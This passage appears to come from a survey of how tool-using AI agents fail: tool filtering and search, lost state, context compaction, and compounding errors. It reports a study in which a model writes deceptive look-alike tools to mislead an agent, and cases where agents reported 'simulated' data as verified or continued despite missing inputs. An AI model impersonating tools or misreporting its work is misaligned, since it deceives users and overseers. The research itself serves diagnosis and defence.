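| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| Every tool whose requirements are met | 5.73 | 65% | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| Every tool on the shortest sequence | 1.90 | 99% | 0.03 | 2,555 |
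| Next tool on the shortest sequence | 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 2,405 |

Keyword matching saved tokens but did worse than showing every tool, as expected if it dropped needed tools and kept similar ones. The fourth row is harder to explain because, if the contracts are correct, its list always includes the right next tool, and all its distractors are also among the full 100. Babu and Iyer point out that a usable tool may not be useful, but this does not explain why models did worse with the smaller list than with the full set. Premature calls to tools that write, send or delete were rare under every method, at no more than 0.06 per task.

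The 99% in the last row is mainly a result about planning. The instructions told the model to call exactly one of the visible tools, so when the filter left only one visible, the model had no choice of tool. The researchers also supplied the contracts and the goal of every task. Their experiment shows that models can complete such tasks when a correct plan determines which tools they use, but it doesn't measure how often a real harness could produce that plan.

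The averages also don't show how widely the models differed. With all 100 tools visible, Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite completed every task, while Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48%. With the filter, Haiku completed 94%. For Sonnet 4, the main benefit was lower cost, as token use fell from 24,858 to 1,819 per task.

Contracts would be harder to write for toolkits from different developers, because someone has to give each piece of information a single name across all the toolkits and make sure no two pieces share a name. If the university's student number and Canvas's own number both appear as `student_id`, the filter will find a sequence of tools that Canvas rejects. The filter also tracks only whether a value is available, not whether it is correct. If `search_events` returns the wrong appointment, the agent still has an event ID, so the filter will offer `update_event`.

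### Tool search and the cost of hiding a tool

Model providers now let the model search for tools itself. Anthropic's *tool search* guide for developers describes a harness that gives the agent a summary of the available tools instead of their full definitions. When the agent needs a tool that isn't loaded, it writes a search, and the harness loads the three to five most relevant tools. GitHub's *tool search* works similarly for its command-line coding agent, which starts with only its built-in tools. One reason GitHub gives is that a few dozen definitions can take up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens before the agent has done any work.

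According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool* documentation, Claude gets worse at picking the right tool once more than 30 to 50 tools are available, and tool search typically cuts the tokens used for definitions by over 85%. In Anthropic's internal tests, as reported by Stacklok, which makes a competing product, tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and that of the later Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Stacklok points out that the test data are not public. The figures also combine the search with everything the model does afterwards, so they do not measure how often the search missed the right tool. The newer model gained less, which fits Babu and Iyer's finding that stronger models handled a full list of tools better.

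Anthropic's ready-made searches use BM25 or text patterns, so they can return look-alike tools, just as any other retriever can. They help with long plans because the agent can write a new search at each step. A teacher's request to "go through the homework emails" has little in common with the description of a grading tool, but when the agent reaches the last step, it can search for "submit grade".

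All of these methods can hide a tool that the agent needs, and the consequences differ.

| Method | Ordinary cost | If it hides a needed tool |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity shortlist | Little beyond the retrieval itself | The agent may not know the tool exists, so it uses a substitute or gives up |
| Tool search | An extra round trip when the agent first looks for a tool | The agent can search again in other words, if it suspects that the tool exists |
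| Contract filter | Someone must write and maintain a contract for every tool | The filter finds no sequence and shows nothing, or follows a wrong one |

Babu and Iyer counted a run as failed if their filter found no sequence. They suggest that a deployed version could instead ask the user for clarification or fall back on retrieval, and could offer extra tools when a call fails. With tool search, an agent in a long conversation may have to search again for tools it has already found, because the harness may remove them when it shortens the history. Anthropic lets developers keep frequently used tools loaded, and considers tool search less useful for a library of fewer than ten tools.

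To test what models do when the right tool is missing, Choi and colleagues removed all the correct functions and left only five distractors from the same branch of mathematics. Claude 4.6 called a tool on 15.2% of questions, down from 65.6%, and still answered 97.8% correctly. Llama3-8B still called tools on 92.9% of questions, and fewer than one in ten of the resulting answers were right. The stronger model apparently detected that no suitable tool was available and solved the problems itself. An agent that lacks a grading tool cannot do that tool's work itself, so its best option is to search again or tell the user.

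### Tools that imitate others or change

Some look-alike tools are deliberate. Anyone can publish a server in an open registry, and a model choosing between servers may have only the servers' own descriptions to judge them by. Yeon and colleagues had a language model write misleading tools that could not do the job, with labels such as "[official]" or "v2", and add them five at a time to a pool of 300. A retriever then showed ten tools to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Llama's chance of choosing a satisfactory tool was at most 81% before the additions and at most 50% after one round, each at 95% confidence.

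The attacking model then rewrote its tools in response to each choice. After ten rounds, the upper limit was 20%, but success required a satisfactory choice in every round, so the one-round result is the fairer comparison with ordinary accuracy. Poor retrieval was only part of the cause, because the ten-round limit rose only to 43% when the researchers made sure that a satisfactory tool was always on the list. All the models in the main tests were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may be harder to mislead.

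A genuine tool can also change after a developer has approved it. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the same calls to 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses although the servers' version numbers stayed the same. The causes the researchers identified were harmless. For example, three weather tools had new content, and three other tools worded their validation errors differently after a reinstallation.

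ProbeID detects such changes by recording a trusted tool's responses to up to 512 test calls, later repeating a secret selection of those calls, and rejecting the tool if the responses differ too much. Chen and colleagues tested it with an agent on 16 tasks after replacing some tools with altered copies that had the same descriptions. The agent received wrong values in 15 tasks without the check and in nine when the check repeated every recorded call. The remaining wrong values came from two tools whose test calls never triggered the altered behaviour. ProbeID also depends on the original tool being trustworthy, and it cannot detect a copy that gives the right responses while secretly sending data elsewhere. The benchmark's own measure of task success was 100% with and without the check, so it did not reflect the wrong values.

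## State lost between toolkits

State is the information an agent has to keep between the steps of a plan. In the homework task, for example, an agent may read the table of Canvas IDs at the start and need the last ID about a hundred calls later. If the harness has cleared the table from the context window by then, the agent has to find the ID again, guess it or stop. A plan that uses several toolkits also has state in several places, and a change in one does not automatically reach the others.

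### Where state lives and how it goes missing

The context window holds values the agent has read, such as a student's Canvas ID. The applications hold records, such as the grades in Canvas and the messages in the mailbox. The harness holds session data, such as logins, open connections and the folder in which the terminal is working. An agent can lose state in four ways:

- A value drops out of the context window. The harness shortens a long result or clears old turns, and the Canvas ID disappears with them.
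- A copy goes stale. The agent lists the submissions at nine o'clock, a student sends a corrected program at ten past, and the agent grades the old one.
- Two applications disagree. The file of Canvas IDs includes a student who has left the course, but Canvas no longer lists that student.
- A session expires. The Canvas login lapses halfway through the class, or the terminal restarts in a different folder and can't find the saved programs.

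An expired session often produces an error message, but the other three usually don't. Now that MCP has no sessions, a harness that clears old turns can also lose the identifiers that servers use to connect one request to the next, such as a shopping basket ID.

### Telling lost state from a reasoning mistake

If an agent gives a 0 to a student whose program works, it may have lost the test result or misjudged it. A developer can find out which by adding the result back to the same model's input and rerunning the step. If the model now succeeds, the missing result caused the error. The developer also needs two controls to confirm that the model can do the step when it has all the information it needs, and that adding an irrelevant value of the same length does not help.

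In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested models on a task that alternates between storing a four-digit number and recalling an earlier one. The harness showed the model only the four latest results. When the number to recall was not among them, four models answered correctly 11.3% of the time on average. Adding an irrelevant number reduced this to 0%, and restoring the right number raised it to 100%. The researchers attribute the 11.3% to lucky guesses, but a blind guess at a four-digit number would almost never succeed. An earlier recall of the same number may have left a copy among the visible results.

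The test is harder to apply when two applications disagree, because someone first has to decide which value is right. Repeating a value may also help a model that overlooked it in a crowded context window, so the developer has to check the run's record to see whether the value was missing or only overlooked.

### The Stepwise Sum experiment

The main task in Mehrotra and colleagues' study is Stepwise Sum, which has 64 steps. Each step brings a new number, *w*, and names two earlier answers. The model adds all three and keeps the last four digits:

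A_t = (w_t + A_r + A_s) mod 10,000

Before every step, the harness clears the context and shows the model only the latest *h* answers. A step can need any of the previous *m* answers, and the model learns which ones only when the step arrives. With *m* = 16 and *h* = 4, a step can need an answer from sixteen steps back, but the model sees only the last four. The first two steps have fewer earlier answers to add.

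Nothing can be missing in the first five steps, because at most four earlier answers exist and the model can see them all. Step 6 could need A₁, which is already out of view, but it doesn't in the run the researchers trace. Step 7 needs A₁ and A₅, but the model can see only A₃ to A₆, so A₁ is the first missing input.

The correct answer to step 7 was 6392. GPT-5.6 submitted 3090 without comment. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed the answers it could see and also submitted 3090, which suggests that both models left A₁ out of the sum or replaced it in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that A₁ was not available and continued anyway. The harness had disabled recovery in this experiment, so none of the models could have looked A₁ up, but they could have declined to answer instead of continuing with an invalid sum.

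GPT-4.1 Mini, the fourth model, got 4% of the steps right even when it could see every answer it needed, and 100% when it had a calculator. Because its problem was arithmetic, the researchers left it out of the memory comparison. They included it in a separate test of recovery, where a model requested earlier results and the harness did the arithmetic. In two of four attempts, GPT-4.1 Mini stopped before tracing everything it needed, while the other models completed all of their attempts. In a larger set of 88 attempts on three tasks, the models completed 69, always with the fewest possible requests, and stopped early in the other 19.

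The three stronger models made no mistakes in Stepwise Sum when they could see all 16 answers. Their accuracy fell to 29% with twelve visible answers, 16% with eight and 9% with four. In all 27 runs with restricted memory, the first error came at the first missing answer. In one run with twelve visible answers, the model made 19 errors at steps with a missing input and 26 at steps where it added correctly but used an earlier wrong answer.

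A missing value did not always cause an error. In a version where the task was to find the largest number instead of the sum, the model often answered correctly because a number still available to it was larger than the missing one.

### How much an agent has to keep

Mehrotra and colleagues also calculate how much information a task requires an agent to keep, which they call the Execution Information Requirement (EIR):

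EIR = log₂ N

N is the number of groups that the possible histories so far fall into. Two histories belong to the same group if every possible later request has the same correct answer after both.

Suppose an agent has run thirty students' programs and recorded whether each one worked. If it still has to enter the grades, it must keep every result, which takes 30 bits. If it only has to report how many programs worked, about 5 bits are enough, because there are 31 possible counts.

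In Stepwise Sum, a later step can require any two of the last 16 answers, so the agent cannot safely discard any of them. Each answer has 10,000 possible values, so the requirement (EIR) is 16 × log₂ 10,000, or about 212.6 bits. Four visible answers provide a quarter of that. An agent with less storage than the EIR may sometimes succeed, but it cannot guarantee a correct result.

Agents can also fail with enough storage if the harness keeps the wrong answers. In a version of Stepwise Sum where models managed their own memory, the three stronger models scored 93% when the harness kept the 16 latest answers. They scored 41% when it kept 16 answers but discarded whichever had gone unused the longest. Restoring the discarded answers brought the score back to 93%, so the gap came from which answers the harness kept.

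The evidence from real work is weaker. The researchers examined 3,592 runs of OpenHands, a coding agent, in which the harness had cut a line that the reference solution later changed. Agents that saw the line again before editing the file succeeded in 48.5% of runs, compared with 35.8% for those that never saw it again. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for task difficulty. Their estimate of how much information each run needed did not predict failure after a similar adjustment.

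Ordinary tasks may also require less memory than Stepwise Sum. In 318 customer-service runs, the median retail run needed at most four database records at once, and the median airline run needed at most two. Grading a class of thirty requires more, unless the agent finishes grading one student before starting the next.

### Hidden settings, the order of steps and length

Some state doesn't appear in the user's request or in any tool result until a call fails. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this, with 34 tools on a simulated phone and 1,032 scenarios. The phone needs cellular service to send a message, and the agent has to turn off low-battery mode before it can turn on cellular service. The agent discovers these dependencies from error messages and has to remember its original goal.

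On scenarios with such dependencies, the larger models scored lower than the smaller ones. GPT-4 scored 69 out of 100 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 83, while Claude 3 Opus scored 75 and Claude 3 Sonnet 85. According to Lu and colleagues, the larger models tended to make several calls at once, even when one call depended on another. These models are now old, but an agent can still make the same mistake by sending a grade while the program is running.

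Anand, Wang and Du (2026), in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, isolated the effects of order and memory by using simple scripts in place of language models. Every task in their main experiment has eight operations. For each operation, the script must choose the correct option from two, four or eight, and the correct option depends on one of up to eight stored numbers. A successful operation changes a stored number, and any invalid choice ends the task. Each reply gives all the current numbers in half the tasks and only the latest change in the other half, where the script has to keep track of the numbers itself.

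Four of their eight scripts show the main results.

| Script | Built-in limit | Always succeeds when | Rarely succeeds when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | Always | Never a problem |
| Two-item cache | Remembers two numbers | Replies repeat the numbers, or only two are in use | Eight numbers are in use and replies don't repeat them (about 1%) |
| Four-item scan | Checks four options, then guesses | There are at most four options | There are eight options (about 2%) |
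| Random order | Ignores which operations must come first | Any order is valid | Only one order is valid (1 in 40,320) |

The required order affects only the last script, because the others always choose an operation that is ready. The last script's chance of success is the number of valid orders divided by the 40,320 possible orders. If the eight operations form four pairs, each with a fixed order, 1 in 16 random orders is valid. If they form two groups of four, and all of the first group must come before the second, only 1 in 70 is valid, although both tasks have eight operations and their longest chain of dependent operations is two.

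Length alone is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. These tasks are equally long, yet the same script can succeed every time or almost never, depending on how the operations are related. Length matters when a script already has a relevant weakness. In a further experiment, Anand and colleagues increased the number of operations from four to sixteen. The two-item cache's success rate fell from 13% to zero when replies did not repeat the numbers, but it succeeded every time when they did.

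The researchers built the scripts to fail in particular ways, so these percentages don't measure how often language models fail. In a small trial, GPT-6 Luna completed two of three tasks when replies repeated the numbers and none of three when they did not. Repeating values may have a similar effect on this model, but six tasks are too few to support a conclusion.

### Writing identifiers down

The simplest remedy is for the agent or harness to keep a separate list of the values it will need. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes instructions for shortening an agent's history that require the model to copy IDs, web addresses, file paths and dates unchanged into a section called "Exact identifiers". For the homework task, such a list could include each student's email address, Canvas ID and test result.

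In a test by Mehrotra and colleagues, storing each value in the record under its own label gave accuracy 26 to 33 percentage points higher than storing the values as free text. All four models benefited, and both conditions used the same rule for discarding old values.

Letting the model decide what to write down, instead of discarding whichever value had gone unused the longest, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 66% to 76% and GPT-5.6's from 65% to 75%, but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's from 62% to 44%.

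A written record can also preserve an error. If the agent writes down a classmate's Canvas ID by mistake, it will copy the wrong ID at every later step. Because the record is a copy, it can go out of date when the data in the application changes.

### Reading the source again

An agent that has lost a value, or whose copy may be out of date, can retrieve it again from the application. Mehrotra and colleagues had models store 16 numbers and then answer questions about them. With only four numbers in view and no way to look up the rest, the models answered 19% of the questions correctly. When they could look up each missing number with a single request, accuracy was at least 99.8%.

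Some values take more work to recover than others. An agent can recover a lost Canvas ID by checking the file once, but to recover a lost test result it has to find the email, save the attachment and run the program again. In the version of the task that asked for the largest number, when models had to recover missing inputs, the average number of requests per run rose from 9 to 322 as the visible memory shrank. Accuracy still fell from 100% to 85%.

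No memory strategy can replace re-reading when someone else changes the data. Anand and colleagues tested this by randomly replacing the stored numbers after each operation. The exact script, which otherwise never failed, completed no tasks when it received the numbers only at the start, 0.29% when it received the current numbers at every second step, and all of them when it received the current numbers at every step. Real records change much less often, so an agent could reasonably re-read only those that matter for an action it cannot easily undo.

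Even after the agent re-reads a record, the record may change again before the next write, and each extra result takes up room in the context window. If the two applications hold conflicting records, reading both again will not show which is correct, so the agent needs a rule about which one to trust, such as treating Canvas as the authority on who is in the course.

### Summarizing the context

When the context window fills, many harnesses replace the older history with a summary, a process called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model then receives only the shortened history, so it no longer sees whatever the summary left out.

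A useful summary of an agent's history has to include many details. For *CompAct-Bench* (2026), annotators read agents' histories at 200 points and listed what each agent needed to continue, an average of 27.9 items. About 38% of the items were facts such as names and values, 24% concerned progress, 21% were goals and restrictions, and 17% recorded what the agent had confirmed, ruled out or left open. The errors they looked for in summaries included reopening a settled question and changing a restriction.

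*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes specific numbers and exceptions as the first details lost when summaries favour general patterns. For example, "The agent has matched all students to their Canvas accounts" is a reasonable summary, but the agent can't use it to enter the next grade because it doesn't say which account belongs to which student.

An agent can also misjudge its progress. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared the next actions agents took when given a summary of their history with those they took when given the full history. Agents working from a summary were more likely to keep acting after the task was finished. In the homework task this might do no harm, since entering the same grade twice changes nothing, but an agent that emails students their results could send every message again.

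Checking a summary against the original text does not settle whether the summary is good enough, because that depends on what the agent does later, as *Slipstream* (2026) argues. A harness can reduce the risk of losing information the agent needs by handling each kind of information differently. The harness in *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) keeps some values exactly, summarizes some, drops some, and replaces others with pointers to the stored originals. It checks an object's identity, version and contents before using a pointer to it, which guards against stale copies.

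### Passing values through code

When a script keeps values in variables, the model doesn't have to copy them between tools. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) compared scripts with ordinary tool calls in a simulated office with 12 MCP servers and 42 tools. Each model attempted 119 tasks. The scripts could use written descriptions of each tool's output, such as its field names. Rai later repeated the test without those descriptions.

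| Model | Ordinary calls | Scripts with descriptions | Scripts without descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Scripts with descriptions of tool outputs used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than ordinary calls. Gemma's gain in success was small enough to be due to chance. Without the descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with scripts than with ordinary calls, because a model has to know the shape of a result before it can write code that uses it. With ordinary calls, the model sees each result before it writes the next call. MCP makes output schemas optional, so real toolkits will often lack these descriptions.

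The first two columns differ in tool access as well as in the use of scripts. With ordinary calls the model saw all 42 tools, but with scripts it had to search for the ones it needed. Rai also ran both methods after a smaller model had selected the tools. Success still rose with scripts, from 82% to 98% for Qwen, from 87% to 93% for Gemma and from 56% to 67% for Nemotron. The tasks came from only 21 templates, and Rai wrote the descriptions by hand, so the size of the benefit may differ elsewhere.

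*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 14 models. On chains of 2 to 20 calls, scripts raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 81% to 96% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 98% to 40%. GPT-4.1's scripts often crashed because it wrote the code for a line break instead of an actual line break. The simulated tools only returned the arguments they received, so the models had to work out the intermediate values themselves. The experiment therefore does not show whether scripts carry values more reliably.

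A script can also repeat a mistake quickly. If it matches emails to Canvas accounts by surname, it may enter the wrong grades for all students who share a surname. The error may go undetected because the model receives only what the script prints at the end.

### When another agent holds the state

A single agent with access to both the mailbox and Canvas can compare them whenever it needs to. An agent that works with other people's agents may have to rely on what those agents report. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own files, tools and instructions and could reach the others only by message.

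In one run, a coordinator asked a legal agent whether it had an approval for a discount. The legal agent replied with the approval record's number and conditions, including a 7% cap on price increases at renewal. The coordinator never passed the record to the agent that maintained the customer database, so the database lacked the approved terms. The information was in one agent's context window, and clearing or shortening the history did not cause the loss.

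Other agents reported documents as "not provided" without contacting the colleague who had them. In a simulated security incident, two agents filed conflicting records of where the attack came from. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a document or source to check another agent's factual claim, although some agents did repeat calculations. The researchers relied partly on automated labels and do not estimate how often each failure occurs.

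Some agents avoided a disagreement by comparing records before filing them. In one negotiation over cloud services, the buyer's agent sent the seller's agent the dates, monthly commitment and discount it was about to record, and asked it to point out any differences. Both then filed the same terms.

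## How an error spreads through a plan, and whether small errors must add up

If an agent loses a student's Canvas ID and guesses one, every later step for that student uses the guess. This is an error cascade, in which one wrong value or state causes errors in later steps. Cascades are one reason to expect agents to fail at long plans. Another is that even a rare mistake becomes likely over enough steps, whether or not one mistake leads to the next.

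### What makes a series of errors a cascade

Suppose two students in the homework task share a surname. Ana Costa's program works, so she should get 10, and Eva Costa's crashes, so she should get 0. A single wrong ID could affect their grades like this:

1. The agent grades Eva first and correctly enters 0 under her Canvas ID, 5047.
2. It then opens Ana's email, looks up "Costa" in the table of IDs and takes Eva's row. It now has 5047 as Ana's ID, when the right number is 5031.
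3. It enters Ana's 10 under 5047. Canvas accepts the call because Eva takes the course, and the 10 replaces Eva's 0.
4. It lists the grades to check that nobody is missing. Ana has no grade, so the agent concludes that she submitted nothing and enters 0.

Eva ends up with 10 and Ana with 0, and no tool has returned an error. If the agent had graded Ana first, Eva's own 0 would have replaced the misplaced 10, and only Ana's grade would have been wrong. The check in step 4 added a second wrong grade because the agent treated a gap in Canvas as evidence about the mailbox.

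Several wrong grades can come from a cascade, from unrelated mistakes, or from a single cause that produced many errors, none of which led to another. A developer can tell these cases apart by correcting the first wrong value and running the rest of the plan again.

| Case | Example | After correcting only the first wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Ana's wrong ID spoils two grades | Both grades come out right |
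| Independent errors | The agent mixes up Ana's ID and also misreads another student's test result | The other student's grade is still wrong |
| Common cause | The file of Canvas IDs is a year old, so ten IDs are wrong | Nine IDs are still wrong |

A single cause can also affect several toolkits at once. If the network fails, for example, the agent may lose access to both the email server and Canvas.

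When one error causes others, the number of failed steps overstates the number of mistakes. *AgentEval* (2026) therefore arranges an agent's steps in a graph and labels each failed step as either a root cause or a consequence of an earlier one. If several earlier steps scored badly, it labels the failure as a consequence of the one with the lowest score, a rule of thumb that can pick the wrong step. A few root causes can have many consequences. In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025), the limits of the model's core abilities accounted for only 5.6% of the problems but may have blocked a further 21% of the software's requirements.

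### The compounding argument

The argument that small errors must add up to frequent failure has four premises:

1. Every step has the same chance of error.
2. The steps are independent, so an error in one does not change the chance of an error in another.
3. Every error is fatal to the task.
4. Nothing repairs an error.

If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes a 20-step plan about 82% of the time, and at 95%, about 36% of the time. Grading a class of thirty involves 120 handovers between toolkits, so at 99% accuracy per handover, the agent would get the whole class right only 30% of the time.

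The same formula also shows how much an agent gains from small improvements. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, adopt assumptions similar to those in a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". They then solve for the number of steps *H* at which the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*:

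H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, *H* is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% lets an agent complete plans about ten times as long, though it adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps.

The result depends heavily on the premises. Suppose half of an agent's runs have no errors, and in the other half each step has a 10% chance of error. The average error rate is 5% per step, but the agent completes 56% of its 20-step plans, compared with 36% if every step in every run had a 5% chance of error. The completion rate is higher because the errors are concentrated in the same runs. The third premise also fails in many cases, such as when an outdated homework file happens to earn the same grade as the latest one.

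### What repairs change

The fourth premise is the easiest to relax mathematically. Suppose the state of the task is either correct or wrong. At each step, a correct state becomes wrong with probability *e*, and the agent repairs a wrong state with probability *r*. If *P*ₙ is the chance that the state is correct after *n* steps, then:

Pₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)Pₙ + r(1 − Pₙ)

The first term covers a state that was correct and stayed correct, and the second covers a state that was wrong until the agent repaired it. If the task starts in a correct state, the solution is:

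Pₙ = r/(e + r) + (e/(e + r))(1 − e − r)ⁿ

The table gives the results for an error rate of 5% per step.

| Repair rate per step | Correct after 20 steps | Correct after 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0.2% |
| 0.03 | 49% | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 91% |

Without repairs, the formula reduces to *p*ⁿ and success falls towards zero. With any repairs at all, success levels off at r/(e + r), where repairs balance new errors. Small errors therefore don't have to add up, even in a very long plan, as long as the agent keeps finding and correcting them.

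In the last row, 9% of runs still end with an error. Most of these errors were made in the last few steps, so the agent had little time to correct them. Three more steps of checking, with the same repair rate and no new errors, would reduce the 9% to about 1%.

This model still overestimates reliability for some tasks. It treats the task as a single state, but the homework task ends with thirty grades. If each grade had an independent 91% chance of being right, all thirty would be right only about 6% of the time. The model also assumes that an old error is as easy to repair as a new one. An agent can change a grade in Canvas, but it can't take back an email that a student has already read.

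### Whether the error rate stays the same

Sinha and colleagues tested the first two premises with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

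Accuracy also fell as the turns went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varying how many were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The model made more mistakes when its history contained more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, so length alone was not the problem. But they too made more mistakes when their history contained errors. This may be because language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before.

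Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old answers from the context helped models that did not reason first, but telling them to check their work did not fully solve the problem. Most current agents use reasoning models, so self-conditioning may affect them less, although the experiment tested only one family of them.

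An error can cascade even if the model does not self-condition. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. A model could therefore score 100% on every turn after its first mistake and still finish with the wrong sum. Similarly, an agent that has mistaken Eva's ID for Ana's can carry out every remaining step correctly and still change the wrong student's grade.

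Evidence about longer and more varied tasks comes mainly from METR, a research organisation that records how long people need for a task and how often agents complete it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. The agent's success rate would then halve each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed half of the tasks that take people 59 minutes, so under Ord's proposal it would complete about a quarter of two-hour tasks.

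Ord took the rough fit between a constant failure rate and METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. But a constant rate implies that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that they were only between a sixth and a quarter as long.

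In February 2026 Ord changed position. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a curve with an extra parameter, *k*, which allows the failure rate to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

*S*(*t*) is the success rate on tasks that take people time *t*, and *s* sets the scale. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concludes from this that agents do better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than a constant failure rate would predict.

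However, a falling curve can arise even if the failure rate never changes within any task. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and half have one of 100 minutes. Overall, 28% of attempts fail in the first ten minutes, 22% of the remaining ones fail in the next ten, and 16% of those still remaining fail in the ten after that. The rate seems to fall because attempts at the harder tasks tend to fail sooner, leaving mostly attempts at the easier ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves cannot rule it out. The same curve is also consistent with a failure rate that rises during each task.

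Zhao's solution is to compare repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. In general, two successes at a task of length *t* are as likely as one success at a task of length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*, which is 3.2 times as long when *k* is 0.6 and 1.4 times as long when *k* is 2.

In METR's data, the median for the strongest models was 1.3 times in one release and 1.4 in another, which points to a rising failure rate. In the first release, all five of the strongest models had results clearly below 2, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the second, this was true of three of the five models with enough data. When Zhao used only tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated, none of the ten strongest models in the second release had a clear result. No model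 in either release showed clear evidence of a falling rate.

Even the clear results could mean either that agents' errors compound during a task or that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. Zhao suggests testing the same task at several lengths, but METR's data don't include such tests. None of these analyses counts steps or crossings between toolkits, so none gives a value of *p* for the compounding argument.

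### Looking for the first error

Studies of failed runs show more directly how errors persist. Wang and colleagues, whose definitions of faults and errors appear above, had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and mark where each failure began. In the 88 runs with numbered steps, the median starting point was 18% of the way through. The failure typically became visible two-thirds of the run later.

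In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the task failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 cases, an agent mentioned the evidence and carried on. One checking agent, for example, noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the wrong state. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but was still based on the same mistaken belief.

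These runs offer little support for the assumption that steps are independent, because in 74 of them the agents kept and reused a wrong state. But in 34 runs, a second, unrelated fault also contributed to the failure, so fixing the first would not have been enough.

Humans have not fully checked Claude's annotations. They came within one step of existing human labels in 59% of the 88 runs. The comparison is inexact because the human annotators marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while Claude marked the earliest error that led to it. In Ana's case, both would mark step 2. If step 2 had followed from an earlier decision to match students by surname, Claude would mark that decision instead.

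AgentRx, Microsoft's tool for diagnosing failed runs, looks for another point, the moment when a run becomes unrecoverable (*Systematic debugging for AI agents*). In the grading example, that moment comes long after the first error because the agent can correct both grades until it stops. If Canvas emailed grades to students immediately, some of the harm would be irreversible from step 3.

Failed runs alone can't show what share of errors are fatal, because they exclude the runs in which an agent made a mistake and still succeeded. *Aegis* (2025), which examined 142 failed runs, also leaves out mistakes that the agent corrected without affecting the outcome, such as a mistyped command. This makes sense for finding the causes of failure, but testing the third and fourth premises requires successful runs too.

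A stronger test is to correct the suspected error and see whether the agent then succeeds. *AgentDebug: Where LLM Agents Fail and How They can Learn From Failures* (ICML 2026) comes close to this by identifying the root cause of a failure and giving the agent feedback about it. This raised task success by a relative 26% across three benchmarks, which would mean, for example, a rise from 50% to 63%. The gain suggests that the agent could avoid many of the failures once it knew what had gone wrong, although an agent that tries again will sometimes succeed by chance.

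### Measuring how far an error spreads

Researchers can also study an error's effects by inserting it deliberately. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with groups of agents that answered questions by combining facts from several documents. They ran every question twice under the same conditions, with and without the error, and compared what each agent received and wrote. They tested six ways of arranging the agents, including a chain, a vote and a debate, and three Qwen models.

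The main result is that average accuracy fell far more when all the agents received the error (16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model) than when only one did (about 2 to 4 points). When only one agent received it, the others still had the correct information, so the group had a chance to reject the error. The arrangement of the agents also mattered. When the error was in the shared input, one model's accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a group where all the agents were connected, but only from 34% to 28%, its smallest drop, in a group that gave feedback over several rounds.

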